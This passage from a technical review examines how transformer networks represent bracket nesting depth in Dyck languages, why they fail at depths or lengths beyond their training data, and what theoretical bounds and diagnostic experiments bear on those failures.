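A model with separate codes can fail at a new depth by producing either an arbitrary vector or the code for depth D again. It would repeat the code for D if the MLP's units switched on one by one as depth increased and then stayed on, because nothing would change once the last unit was on.

| Code | At depth D + 1 | Further out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, arbitrary vector for new depths | close to guessing | close to guessing at every depth |
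| Separate, last code reused | correct right after an opening bracket, wrong after a nested pair has closed | the same pattern at every depth |
| Graded | mostly correct, with a smaller margin | accuracy falls gradually, and wrong choices come mainly from nearby depths |

Suppose a network trained to depth 2 gives depth 3 the same code as depth 2, and reads `([{}`. After `{`, the head correctly selects `{`, the latest opening bracket with a matching code. After `}`, the depth is back at 2 and the top of the stack is `[`. But `{` has the same code as `[` and is more recent, so the head selects `{` and the network predicts a second `}`. Reaching depth 3 has caused an error at depth 2, even though the network was trained on that depth.

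Long-distance accuracy would reveal this problem, because every pair it scores has other brackets inside it. If depths 10 and above shared a code, the head would always select one of those inner brackets instead of the matching one. With 20 bracket types, the prediction would then be right about 5 per cent of the time.

Only tests at depths beyond the training maximum can distinguish these possibilities. Valle and Reid held back every second depth from training, and their networks still did well. But a string 20 deep passes through depth 19, so the networks were trained to track that depth even if no training string had a maximum depth of 19. Success between training depths therefore doesn't show that a code is graded.

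### Heads and layers tied to depths

There is little direct evidence of attention heads that specialize in particular depths. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It studied seven pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to finish a line of code with one, two, three or four closing parentheses, and each of these groups was a single token in their vocabularies. The researchers checked which of the four tokens was favoured by the output of each attention head and of each MLP neuron that strongly affects these tokens. They counted a head or neuron as accurate for a given number of parentheses if it favoured the right token in at least 70 per cent of the examples.

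Most accurate components were accurate for only one number. Across the seven models, 145 heads were accurate for only one number and 24 for more than one. Among neurons, the counts were 4,517 and 17.

These figures have a simpler explanation than depth-specific parts. A head that promotes three parentheses on every input scores 100 per cent when three is the answer and zero otherwise, so it counts as a specialist without tracking depth at all. Rai and colleagues found no components that reliably promoted a token only when it was correct, which suggests that many of the specialists were of this kind. The architecture also limits how general neurons can be, because each one pushes a fixed set of tokens up or down and so can serve at most two of the four answers.

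One head in CodeLlama, a model trained on code, was almost always right for all four numbers of parentheses, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open. The GPT-2 models never produced four parentheses correctly. Yet when the researchers amplified the most reliable components, accuracy in some models rose from 0 to around 100 per cent. So at least some models failed despite having a component that could handle the greatest depth.

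The evidence that models assign a separate layer to each nesting level is even weaker. The networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* handle ten levels of nesting with two layers and one head per layer, so they cannot reserve a layer or a head for each depth. If these networks do separate depths, they must do so in their internal representations.

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) reports a larger test, which used nested true-or-false expressions instead of bracket strings. It compares GPT-2-style networks of different sizes at depths of up to 10, twice the greatest training depth. Accuracy declined in almost the same way in all of them, and the small four-layer and large eight-layer versions differed by no more than 1 per cent at any depth. This is weak evidence against the idea that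 each layer handles one level. The larger networks might then be expected to reach deeper, but training to depth 5 did not require them to use their extra layers for deeper levels.

Attention patterns alone would be an unreliable guide to such roles. Wen and colleagues trained several three-layer networks with the same architecture on the same data, and the third-layer attention patterns on a single test string looked very different from one network to the next.

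### Evidence about the codes themselves

Researchers often look for depth codes with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal vectors. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses a probe with one class per depth and finds depth information in networks trained on related languages, where each bracket type only has to balance separately. But this probe has no class for an unseen depth, so it cannot show how the code continues to such depths.

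A probe that outputs a number can predict depths beyond those used to fit it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* fitted one on strings at most 4 deep and applied it to strings at least 8 deep. The correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.38, compared with 0.67 for a probe tested on strings like those used to fit it. The squared error on the deep strings was twice the error from always guessing their average depth.

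The codes for greater depths therefore don't continue along the straight line that the probe fitted at shallow depths. Separate codes for each depth would produce this result, but so would a graded code that follows a curve, like the quarter circle in the two-layer construction. The remaining correlation doesn't distinguish between the two, because deep strings also contain many shallow positions. The network itself had been trained on strings up to depth 10, so only the probe was extrapolating.

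In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, a language model pretrained on text and code, represents open brackets. They approximated the part of its internal vectors that depends on the stack as a sum with two terms for each occupied level, one for the level itself and one for the type of bracket there.

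With four bracket types, each level needs one dimension to show whether it is occupied and three to show the type. Fifteen levels with completely separate codes would therefore need 60 dimensions. In a middle layer of Pythia, ten dimensions captured 95 per cent of the fitted code's squared size. The four bracket types formed nearly the same shape at every level, but it was about six times as large at level 15 as at level 1. Pythia thus reuses many of the same directions at different levels and changes their scale, as a graded code might.

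The model also relies on this kind of code. When Ji and colleagues removed a version of the code fitted to six levels from the components that write it, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. But Pythia's training data had no fixed depth limit, so the study can't show what happens just past such a limit.

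### Networks trained to depth 10

*Interpretability Illusions* tests unseen depths most directly. The researchers trained three networks from different random starts on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). Training lasted 100,000 steps with 128 strings per step, so each network trained on every string about 64 times. The networks use learned absolute position embeddings and have 32 dimensions. The researchers chose that size because it was the smallest they tried that consistently scored over 99 per cent on new strings from the training distribution.

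The measure was long-distance accuracy, and each test set had 20,000 strings.

| Test strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bracket patterns that occur in training | perfect early in training |
| New patterns, up to 32 tokens | near-perfect later in training |
| New patterns, more than 32 tokens | near-perfect later in training |
| From Dyck-(20, 20), maximum depth at least 10 | about 75 per cent |

The 75 per cent accuracy covers every long-distance bracket in the deep strings, not only those at new depths. A string 15 deep also has brackets at depths 1 to 10. If half the scored brackets were at familiar depths and the network got all of those right, its accuracy on the others would be 50 per cent. Some of the deep strings may contain no new depth, since strings with a maximum depth of exactly 10 were included. If opening and closing brackets were equally likely, about one deep string in twelve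 would contain no new depth.

The researchers therefore also sorted accuracy by the depth at the scored bracket and by the greatest depth in the string. The networks still succeeded at depths 11 and 12 but did worse at greater depths. This rules out the strictest version of the separate-codes view, in which accuracy falls to chance at the first unseen depth. It also rules out the possibility that the networks simply reused the code for depth 10, because long-distance pairs at depths 11 and 12 enclose even deeper brackets, and an attention head that couldn't distinguish those from the stack top would have failed.

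Plots of the second-layer queries and keys help to explain the partial success. Their direction varies with depth, and their length increases with position. A dot product is larger when the vectors are longer and more closely aligned, so the head attends most to brackets at the current depth and, among those, to the latest. On the deeper test strings, the codes for unseen depths appeared roughly where the pattern would place them, but they were closer together.

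When the codes for different depths are close together, a bracket's recency can outweigh its depth. If the codes of two depths are 15 degrees apart, the model selects a later bracket at the wrong depth over the stack top only if the later bracket's vector is more than 3.5 per cent longer. At 5 degrees, 0.4 per cent is enough. These angles are only illustrative, but they show how a graded code could work one or two levels past the training limit and then begin to fail.

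The networks didn't follow the two-layer construction exactly. First-layer attention was broad but gave extra weight to the first token, and the values it averaged carried each bracket's type and position as well as whether it was opening or closing. The networks may therefore have used another method alongside depth matching.

### Errors two levels off

When a network predicted the wrong bracket at one of the shallower depths, its second-layer attention usually went to a bracket two levels too high or too low. In the string `([{([])`, for example, the depth has returned to 3 and the stack top is `{`. If the network attended two levels too low, to the first `(`, which is still open, it would wrongly predict `)`. If it attended two levels too high, to the second `[`, which has already closed, it would wrongly predict `]`.

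The plots suggest why the errors skip a level. One component of the queries and keys has opposite signs at odd and even depths. A bracket one level off therefore gets a low attention score, and the nearest depths the model can confuse with the correct one are two levels away.

The network may not need to count to get this signal. The depth is odd exactly when the number of brackets so far is odd, so learned position vectors could supply the signal directly. This is an inference, because the plots show that the signal exists but not where it comes from. Skipping a position number in the middle of a string would test it. If the signal comes from position, brackets before the gap would no longer match those after it.

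If the inference is right, part of the depth code extends automatically to depths 11 and 12, as long as the positions are familiar. The network would then need to distinguish depth 11 only from depths 9 and 13, not from 10 and 12, which roughly doubles the gap between the codes it must separate. Position, as well as a graded depth code, would help explain its success just beyond the training depths.

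Errors two levels off are also weaker evidence for a graded code than they appear. Depth changes slowly along a string, so recent brackets are mostly at nearby depths. A head that attended at random to one of the recent brackets with the right odd-even signal would often be off by exactly two levels. A preference for nearby depths beyond what their frequency in the string explains would be stronger evidence.

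### Giving all attention to one bracket

Even if the head gives the correct bracket the highest score, softmax can give the other brackets more total weight. To see how often this happened, the researchers replaced the second layer's softmax with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

This made almost no difference on familiar depths, because the trained head already put nearly all its weight on one bracket. It slightly raised accuracy on the deep strings. A breakdown of the results in the earlier version of *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* shows that the gain came mainly at greater depths and in cases where the original head had ranked the correct bracket first.

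This gain is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of codes for new depths. If the network had no code for depth 13, its head would have no basis for ranking the right bracket first. Graded codes that have become crowded would explain why the head ranks it first by only a small margin. Attention spread over other brackets then causes the rest of the failure.

But most of the errors remain. The networks got about a quarter of the scored brackets wrong, so even a gain of five percentage points, which would be more than slight, would leave four-fifths of those errors. In most of the remaining cases, the head presumably gave the highest score to the wrong bracket, which sharper attention cannot correct. The net gain may also combine corrected answers with new errors. If the top-scoring bracket has the wrong type but several others have the correct one, softmax can give the right answer and one-hot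 attention the wrong one.

### Simplifications that fail on deeper strings

*Interpretability Illusions* mainly examines whether a simplified copy of a network predicts what the original will do. This matters for depth codes because researchers usually see them only in simplified form, such as a two-dimensional plot. The study collected the second-layer queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and found the directions in which they varied most. It then reran the network with only those directions kept.

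Even a copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made almost all the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar patterns, but it often made different predictions on strings with new patterns or new depths. Familiar patterns are short and require little of the depth code, so a copy can match the original on them without capturing the full code.

With eight dimensions, the copy made errors broadly similar to the original's on the deep test strings, but it did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Eight dimensions can hold only eight perpendicular directions. If the network had used a separate perpendicular direction for each of its ten training depths, the copy should have done badly at those depths too. This argues against perpendicular codes for each depth, but separate codes can also sit at smaller angles to one another and fit in fewer dimensions.

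The copy, which failed at depths 11 and 12, lacked directions that varied little in the training data, and without them the unseen depths were harder to distinguish. The researchers suggest that the original network may represent greater depths partly in these directions. If so, its code does not simply continue the curve visible in a plot of the training depths, and someone who studied only that plot would underestimate how deep the network could generalize.

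Grouping the queries and keys into clusters gave similar results. With 16 clusters each, most query clusters corresponded to a particular depth, and the nearest key cluster usually corresponded to the same depth. Some clusters mixed depths two levels apart. A copy of the network that replaces every vector with the centre of its cluster was again less faithful to the original on new patterns and depths. Clusters fitted to training strings have no centre for depth 11, so the copy behaves like a network with a separate code for each depth, and the original network did better than the copy.

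### Deeper nesting in Java

The same study trained larger networks, with four layers and four heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions. It treated round, square and curly brackets as the three bracket types. Brackets were nested at most three deep in the 202,395 training functions and more deeply in a test set of 2,817 functions. Other test sets contained JavaScript, PHP and Go.

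The simplified copies, each with one attention head reduced to fewer dimensions, matched the original about as well on deeper Java functions as on shallower ones, but less well on the other languages. The researchers suggest that in human-written code the surrounding text often reveals which bracket comes next, so a network depends less on an exact encoding of depth.

This is weak evidence that deeper nesting causes no trouble in code. The comparison averaged over all characters, most of which are letters, spaces and punctuation that don't depend on bracket depth. It also measured agreement between copy and original, not accuracy. For closing brackets alone, agreement was lower in the deeper functions. The gap grew somewhat when the researchers reassigned the bracket types at random and added more types, which removed clues from the context. The deeper functions were also longer, averaging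 356 characters compared with 240 for the shallower ones.

### Whether the deeper strings are simply longer

The same objection applies to the bracket results, where the 75 per cent might reflect length instead of depth. The study discarded strings longer than 512 tokens from all its sets, so no test string went beyond the positions that training strings could reach. Late positions may still have been rare in training.

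By a rough calculation that assumes the sampler opens and closes brackets with equal probability, training strings that reach depth 10 average about 155 tokens. Strings from Dyck-(20, 20) that reach depth 10 average about 220, so they are around 40 per cent longer. The average training string may be shorter still, since it need not reach depth 10.

This difference seems too small to explain the errors on its own, because the networks had near-perfect accuracy on new patterns longer than 32 tokens, and some of those strings would have been as long as many of the deep ones. But the sets were not matched for length, so comparing shallow and deep strings of the same length would give a clearer answer.

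Bhattamishra and colleagues tested models on deeper strings while keeping the range of lengths fixed. Accuracy still fell gradually over the first five unseen depths, as expected if the models encode depth on a graded scale. Their score covered whole strings, including many predictions at familiar depths, so it doesn't show exactly where the errors occurred.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) separates the effects of depth and length most clearly. It describes a small transformer trained on inputs nested at most one level deep. The model was right on all flat inputs of 1,000 tokens but always wrong on `((id))`, which has five tokens. Neither dilution nor unfamiliar positions can easily explain a failure on such a short input.

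Accuracy here collapsed at the first unseen depth, unlike in the networks trained to depth 10. It may have collapsed because there were only two training depths, which a lookup table with two entries fits as well as any graded rule. When the researchers added deeper examples to the training data, the network handled pure nesting up to depth 7 but no longer generalized to long inputs. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens. If the added examples did too, they nested at most five deep, and the network had again gone two levels past its training depth.

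## Whether the failures come from the architecture or from training

The small transformer that always failed on `((id))` could handle deeper nesting after training on deeper examples, so its architecture did not cause the failures, at least at those depths. Researchers disagree about whether this holds in general. Some argue that no transformer of fixed size can match brackets at every length, so each must fail at some length. Others argue that suitable weights exist but training does not find them.

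Training failures can have two causes. The optimizer may miss the solution even though the training strings determine it. Or several rules may fit the strings equally well, so that no optimizer could identify the intended one. More training steps can help with the first problem, but the second requires longer or deeper strings.

### What a network of fixed size can compute

The answer depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) makes the strictest assumption, that the network rounds every value to one of a finite set of numbers, even inside attention. It proves that such a network, with softmax attention and no positional encoding, recognizes only the languages that a partially ordered automaton can recognize. Such an automaton reads one token at a time, has finitely many states and never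 returns to a state it has left. But a machine that checks `()()()` has to return to depth zero after every pair, so the network cannot recognize any Dyck-(k, D), even Dyck-(1, 1).

The limit comes from rounding. If a head spreads its attention over enough tokens, each weight becomes so small that it rounds to zero, and those tokens no longer affect the head's output. The practical importance of this limit depends on how many tokens it takes to reach it. A running total that grows by ones stops increasing at about 16.8 million in 32-bit arithmetic and at 2,048 in 16-bit arithmetic. Most test strings in the bracket experiments are shorter than even 2,048 tokens.

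Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of languages. The networks generalized perfectly to longer strings on languages inside the class, but made errors on languages outside it whatever the learning rate or random seed. These results closely match the theory, but rounding is unlikely to cause errors at a few hundred tokens, so the languages inside the class may simply be easier to learn.

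The answer changes if precision inside attention can grow with the logarithm of the string's length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) also considers these networks, which recognize exactly the languages that have a C-RASP program. The program for Dyck-(1, 4) checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 at every position and ends at 0. Two layers are enough for this at any length.

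Yang and Chiang suspected that Dyck-2 without a depth bound has no C-RASP program. A theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) settles this question, although they apply it to copying and addition instead of brackets. Suppose Alice holds the first half of a string of 2N tokens and Bob holds the second. For any C-RASP program, Alice can send Bob a message of C log N bits that lets him work out everything the program computes in his half. C depends on the program but not on N.

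Suppose Alice's half consists of N opening brackets. With two types there are 2^N such halves, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. The message can take only about N^C forms, which is fewer than 2^N once N is large, so two different halves must produce the same message. If Bob's half closes only one of them, he still reaches the same verdict on both and is wrong about one. Limiting the depth removes the problem. With two types and D = 10, there are 2,047 possible stacks, or 2,048 possibilities if Alice's half may already contain an error, so 11 bits are enough at any length.

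The table shows whether one network of fixed size can recognize each language at every length.

| Assumptions | Source | Dyck-(k, D) | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision everywhere, softmax | Li and Cotterell | no | no | no |
| Hard attention, precision grows with log n | Hahn; Yao and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Fixed precision outside attention, growing inside | Yang and Chiang; Huang and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
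| Infinite precision, with normalization | Hayakawa and Sato | yes | yes | yes |

### The limit on one-layer networks

A network can also have too few layers. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* proves that a one-layer transformer can recognize Dyck-(2, 2) only if

width × heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)),

where N is the length of the string and p is the number of bits per value. This time Alice holds the odd positions and Bob the even ones. In `()[]()`, Alice has all the opening brackets and Bob all the closing ones, so they have to compare the type of every pair. A single attention layer gives them only a few sums to exchange, and those sums have to carry more bits as the string grows.

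In the paper's experiments, one-layer networks of width 256 were near-perfect up to 100 tokens and did worse on longer strings, while two-layer networks of width 64 stayed near-perfect up to 400. The theorem does not imply that one-layer networks fail at these lengths, although the results seem to confirm it. With one head and 32-bit values, it first rules out a width of 256 at about 36,000 tokens. Either the true limit is much tighter than the proven one, or a one-layer solution exists and training did not find it.

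The theorem also applies only to checking complete strings that may contain errors. Predicting the legal next tokens after a correct prefix is easier. In Dyck-(2, 2), a prefix at depth 2 always ends in an opening bracket, so the last token is the bracket to close next. At depth 1, counting each type separately shows which bracket is open. One layer can both read the last token and count each type, so the theorem does not explain failures in next-token prediction on that language.

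### A guarantee for an idealized learner

Huang and colleagues prove that, for every task in a large class, a certain idealized learner finds weights that generalize. Their proof has five steps.

1. For each n, the learner considers transformers with room for n tokens. It keeps those that reproduce the target exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens.
2. Among these, it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention that depends on position alone. Width costs nothing.
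3. Suppose one idealized transformer solves the task at every length and uses positions only in limited ways. Its positional encodings repeat with a fixed period, and any attention based on position reaches only a fixed distance. A version of it is then always among the candidates, so the lowest score cannot grow without limit.
4. A cap on the score leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner drops it once the training inputs cover that length.
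5. After the last wrong algorithm is gone, every transformer the learner picks is correct up to n tokens, twice the training length.

A faulty depth counter illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a network trained on Dyck-1 counts depth correctly up to 15 but stays at 15 when the string goes deeper. It makes no mistakes on inputs of up to 30 tokens. After 16 opening brackets and 15 closing ones, the counter reads zero while one bracket is still open, so the network wrongly rules out a closing bracket. A learner that sees every input of 31 tokens will drop this algorithm. In general, a counter that cannot go above depth c first fails at 2c + 1 tokens.

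The guarantee covers learned absolute encodings if the network can do the task at any offset within its context and the encodings affect its computation in the same way at every offset. It also covers NoPE when the target has a C-RASP program that doesn't use positions, as Dyck-1 and Dyck-(1, 4) do. Huang and colleagues leave rotary encoding and distance penalties such as ALiBi to future work.

Real training differs from this learner in several ways. It uses a sample of strings instead of all of them, and under a sampler that opens and closes brackets with equal probability, the 31-token prefix that exposes the faulty counter appears about once in a billion samples. Gradient descent also does not minimize the complexity score, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization keeps position-based attention small in wide networks. Unlike ordinary transformers, theirs multiply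 attention scores by the logarithm of the length, which counteracts dilution. Finally, the theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be to rule out every wrong algorithm.

The theory still predicted the experiments well. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The networks generalized on the 13 of 17 regular languages that have a program of the required kind and failed on the other four. But they searched for settings that worked well up to length 100, so the results show that training can find a general solution, not how often it does.

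Networks can still fail on a language that has a program. Dyck-1 and Dyck-(1, 4) both have one, yet nearly all the networks in the search over nine positional encodings failed on them at 256 pairs.

### How long the training strings must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues ask how long the training strings must be for an ideal learner to generalize to longer ones. The learner receives every string up to some length and a limit on the size of the target program. That length is sufficient if all programs within the size limit that fit these strings also agree with one another on all longer strings.

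No algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size limit, even for C-RASP programs with two layers. The proof turns each equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient length, one could find out whether a given equation has a solution by testing every string up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich had already shown that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

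For any limit on program size, some training length is sufficient, because there are finitely many programs within the limit. The theorem is that no general formula gives this length, and the difficult cases are programs that encode hard equations. This does not imply that bracket languages need very long training strings.

Formulas exist for narrower classes, but those classes do not include bounded brackets. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives bounds for one-layer programs and for a restricted set of two-layer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the restricted set does not contain bounded Dyck languages, essentially because its programs cannot compare a difference with a constant, as in "openings minus closings is at most 4". They also prove a bound for networks with fixed precision everywhere, a class for which Li and Cotterell had already ruled out bounded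 brackets. The sufficient length for this class is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case strings that long are necessary.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the simplest case, Dyck-(1, 1), which they write as (ab)*, has a small bound even though it lies outside the classes they analyse.

Work on addition suggests that the length of training examples can matter more than the size of the model. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums. After training on 30 digits, models could add 60-digit numbers, and adding more data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

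They conclude that failures at long lengths must come from "learning dynamics", because the networks in such experiments are large enough to express the solution. That is fair if the term includes the choice of data, since their own theorem describes a learner that optimizes perfectly and can still fail because its training strings are too short.

### How many strings are needed

The number of training strings matters too. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on this number in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, using Dyck-1 as their example. Their learner draws random weights until a network fits all the training strings. This is a crude model of gradient descent, which seems to favour solutions that occupy a large share of the space of possible weights. A simple program occupies a large share of that space in a wide network, because most of the weights can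 take any value without affecting the program.

For a network with L layers and width d, the number of strings needed grows in proportion to L × d, whereas counting parameters alone would give L × d². With seven layers, width 64, 8-bit weights and an allowed error rate of 1 per cent, the formula still gives at least 24 million strings, while Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on 32,000. It also requires seven layers, one for each operation in the program, although two are enough for Dyck-1. The bound is therefore a guarantee, not an estimate of how many strings training needs. It covers only new strings from the training distribution, so it does not show whether training would produce a true depth counter or one that stops at 15.

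Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bring the number and the length of strings together. For N random training strings of up to K tokens over an alphabet of s symbols, they bound the error on longer strings by

constant / (N × a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a success probability of 1/s. C is a sufficient length for the task. If K is below C, there is no guarantee for any number of strings. If K equals C, the learner needs on the order of s^C strings. Take s = 2 and C = 30. Doubling the length from 30 to 60 tokens then reduces the required number of strings by a factor of roughly 600 million. Further increases in length help much less.

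These networks have fixed precision everywhere, so the formula does not apply to brackets, but the same reasoning applies to the faulty counter. Random strings of 31 tokens almost never reveal the fault, while nearly every random string of 256 pairs does, because nearly all of those nest deeper than 15 levels. A few hundred long strings could therefore teach a network more about depth than millions of short ones.

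The size of a task's C-RASP program may also affect how much training data a transformer needs. According to a bound from Zetzsche and colleagues, the number of training strings needed grows at most exponentially with the size of the program. One of their examples is recognizing strings that contain an even number of a's, up to some maximum. The program for this task has to list every allowed number, so it grows with the maximum, and trained transformers fail to generalize even when the maximum is moderate. A program that checks for more than k a's only has to store k in binary, and transformers generalize almost perfectly on this task.

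If brackets behave similarly, increasing D should make the task only slightly harder with one bracket type, where only one constant changes, and much harder with several, where a counting program may need k × D separate differences. This is only an analogy, because the bound is an upper limit and does not cover even Dyck-(1, 1). Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers only partly fit this prediction, since they did better with four types than with two.

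### Training time

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) shows that a network can look incapable of a task because training stopped too early. It revisits tests of sentence structure on which earlier studies had reported complete failure. In one test, a network must turn a statement such as "the dog that can bark will sleep" into the question "will the dog that can bark sleep?". A network that followed word order and moved the first auxiliary verb, "can", would get this wrong, though the same rule works on simpler sentences.

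The networks did learn the structural rule, but only after their performance on sentences like those in training had stopped improving. The study calls this structural grokking. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes it from ordinary grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later handles new ones of the same kind. In structural grokking, the network already handles new examples of the same kind but later changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on ordinary test data therefore doesn't show that this change is still to come.

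On two datasets, adding layers first improved this generalization and then made it worse. The decline is hard to attribute to the architecture, because a deeper network can in principle ignore its extra layers and compute the same thing as a shallower one. The best predictor of success was how closely a network's computation followed the tree structure of the sentence.

The bracket networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* showed a similar delay, mastering new patterns later than familiar ones. Longer training may help less with new depths, because the training strings don't determine how a network should handle them.

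### Evidence that would separate the causes

A single success shows that an architecture can do a task at a given length. One of five networks with the same configuration, differing only in seed, reached 256 pairs on Dyck-1, so the other four must have failed because of training. Failures, however many, are much weaker evidence that an architecture can't do a task, because another seed, learning rate or dataset might have worked.

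Training directly on the difficult lengths tests whether the architecture can handle them without having to extrapolate. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, rotary networks trained at 256 pairs solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with a depth bound of 4, so that architecture has enough capacity for strings of this length. But each network was trained on only one length, and different lengths may need different weights. Training one network on all lengths from 8 to 256 pairs would show whether a single set of weights can handle them all.

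Unbounded Dyck-2 is the best candidate for an architectural limit. It has no C-RASP program, and the rotary networks failed on it beyond 64 pairs even when they trained on strings of the tested length. But they also failed beyond 64 pairs on unbounded Dyck-1, which does have a program, so something else must have limited them there. That may have been the short training of 2,048 steps. Whatever the cause, it could also explain the failure on Dyck-2.

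If the limit is architectural, the length at which a network fails should also increase with its width, number of layers or precision, and stay roughly the same across seeds, longer training and better data. The data were the problem if training a network of the same size on longer strings changes that length, and the optimizer was the problem if more steps on the same strings change it.

Researchers could also compile a bracket-matching program into a transformer's weights, confirm that it handles long strings in ordinary arithmetic, and then continue training it on short ones. If it still matched brackets in long strings afterwards, the general solution would be stable under training and merely hard to find from a random start. If it lost that ability while its training loss stayed low, training on short strings would not be enough to preserve the general rule.

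## Whether the depth count or the bracket lookup breaks

A network that predicts the wrong closing bracket may have miscounted the depth and looked for the top of the stack at the wrong level, or it may have counted correctly and then attended to the wrong bracket. The output looks the same either way, but a fix for one error may not help with the other.

Attention patterns alone can't show whether the depth count or the bracket lookup fails. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, second-layer attention often landed two levels away from the top of the stack. The model may have miscounted the depth by two, or it may have counted correctly but encoded the two depths too similarly. The study analysed mainly the second layer, and could not predict precisely where the codes for new depths would lie without reverse-engineering the lower layers.

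### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

Five changes to the string or the network would help locate the fault. The table gives the predicted result of each change for a network with only one fault. The averaging view has two columns because averaging can weaken either the depth count or the bracket lookup.

| Test | Averaging weakens the count | Averaging weakens the lookup | Positions are unfamiliar | New depths have no code |
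|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Greater depth, same length | no change, or a slow decline if the network normalizes the count | no change | no change | errors begin beyond the training depths |
| (b) Shallow pairs added, same depth | errors increase with length | errors increase, mainly with the number of near-matches | errors begin beyond the training length | no change |
| (c) All positions shifted | no change if BOS supplies the position | no change | errors even on short strings | no change |
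| (d) One-hot attention in the lookup head | errors remain | errors disappear where the right bracket still scores highest | errors remain where the wrong bracket looks more recent | errors remain where the wrong bracket scores highest |
| (e) True depth supplied to the second layer | errors disappear | errors remain | errors disappear only if positions had spoiled the count | errors disappear if the supplied codes are ones the lookup can use |

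Test (c) works only with absolute encodings, because a uniform shift leaves distances unchanged and a NoPE network has no positions to shift. A shift can also damage the count instead of the lookup. For example, if position 9 carries the encoding of position 109, a network that multiplies the average by the position computes a depth of about 36 instead of 3. A small shift that keeps every position inside the training range would show whether the network depends on exact positions, and a larger one would show whether positions outside that range cause further errors.

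### One string made deeper, then longer

For example, a network trained on strings up to depth 6 might read `{}{}{{({}`. The depth is then 3, and the stack top is the round bracket at position 7, so the legal closing bracket is `)`. All the strings below keep that bracket at position 7 and have the same correct answer. The average and the gap between neighbouring possible depths are calculated for a uniform attention head without BOS.

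| Test | String read so far | Tokens | Depth | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `{}{}{{({}` | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| (a) | `{}{{{{({}` | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| (a) | `{{{{{{({}` | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| (b) | `{}{}{{(` and then `{}` eight times | 23 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| (b), rearranged | `{}{}{{(` and then `{{}}` four times | 23 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Test (a) turns closing brackets near the start into opening ones, and each change raises the depth by two. The gap stays at 0.22, the lookup has as many competitors as before, and no token moves, so neither a raw average nor the positions would explain new errors. A network with separate codes for different depths should work at depth 5 and fail at depth 7. For instance, if it gave depths 7 and 8 the same code, it would predict `}`.

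Normalization weakens the contrast. If the network encodes depth as the direction of the vector (depth, 1), the angle to the next possible depth is 7.1 degrees at depth 3, 3.2 degrees at depth 5 and 1.8 degrees at depth 7. A weak count would then also cause more errors as depth rises. But because the angle narrows smoothly, accuracy should already fall between depths 3 and 5, with no abrupt change at the training limit of 6.

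Test (b) keeps the depth fixed and adds bracket pairs after the round bracket. The gap falls from 0.22 to 0.09, which weakens the count. The added pairs also weaken the lookup, because each one returns to depth 3 and leaves a closing bracket with the same depth code as the stack top. In the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, such a bracket scores at most two points below the stack top. If ordinary softmax replaced hard attention, the weight on the round bracket would drop from 86 per cent in the original string to about 40 per cent after eight added pairs.

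So errors in test (b) could come from either step. To tell which, the eight pairs can be rearranged into four groups, each with one pair nested inside another. The rearranged string has the same tokens and the same averages at the round bracket and at the end of the string. But only four closing brackets now return to depth 3, and the weight on the round bracket rises from 40 to about 56 per cent. If accuracy improves, near-matches in the lookup were causing errors, and if it stays the same, the count is the more likely cause. None of the inserted brackets goes deeper than 5, so a lack of codes for new depths cannot affect the comparison.

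### Which tests have been run

Only test (d) has a direct result on bracket networks. One-hot attention helped slightly on deep strings, but most of the errors remained.

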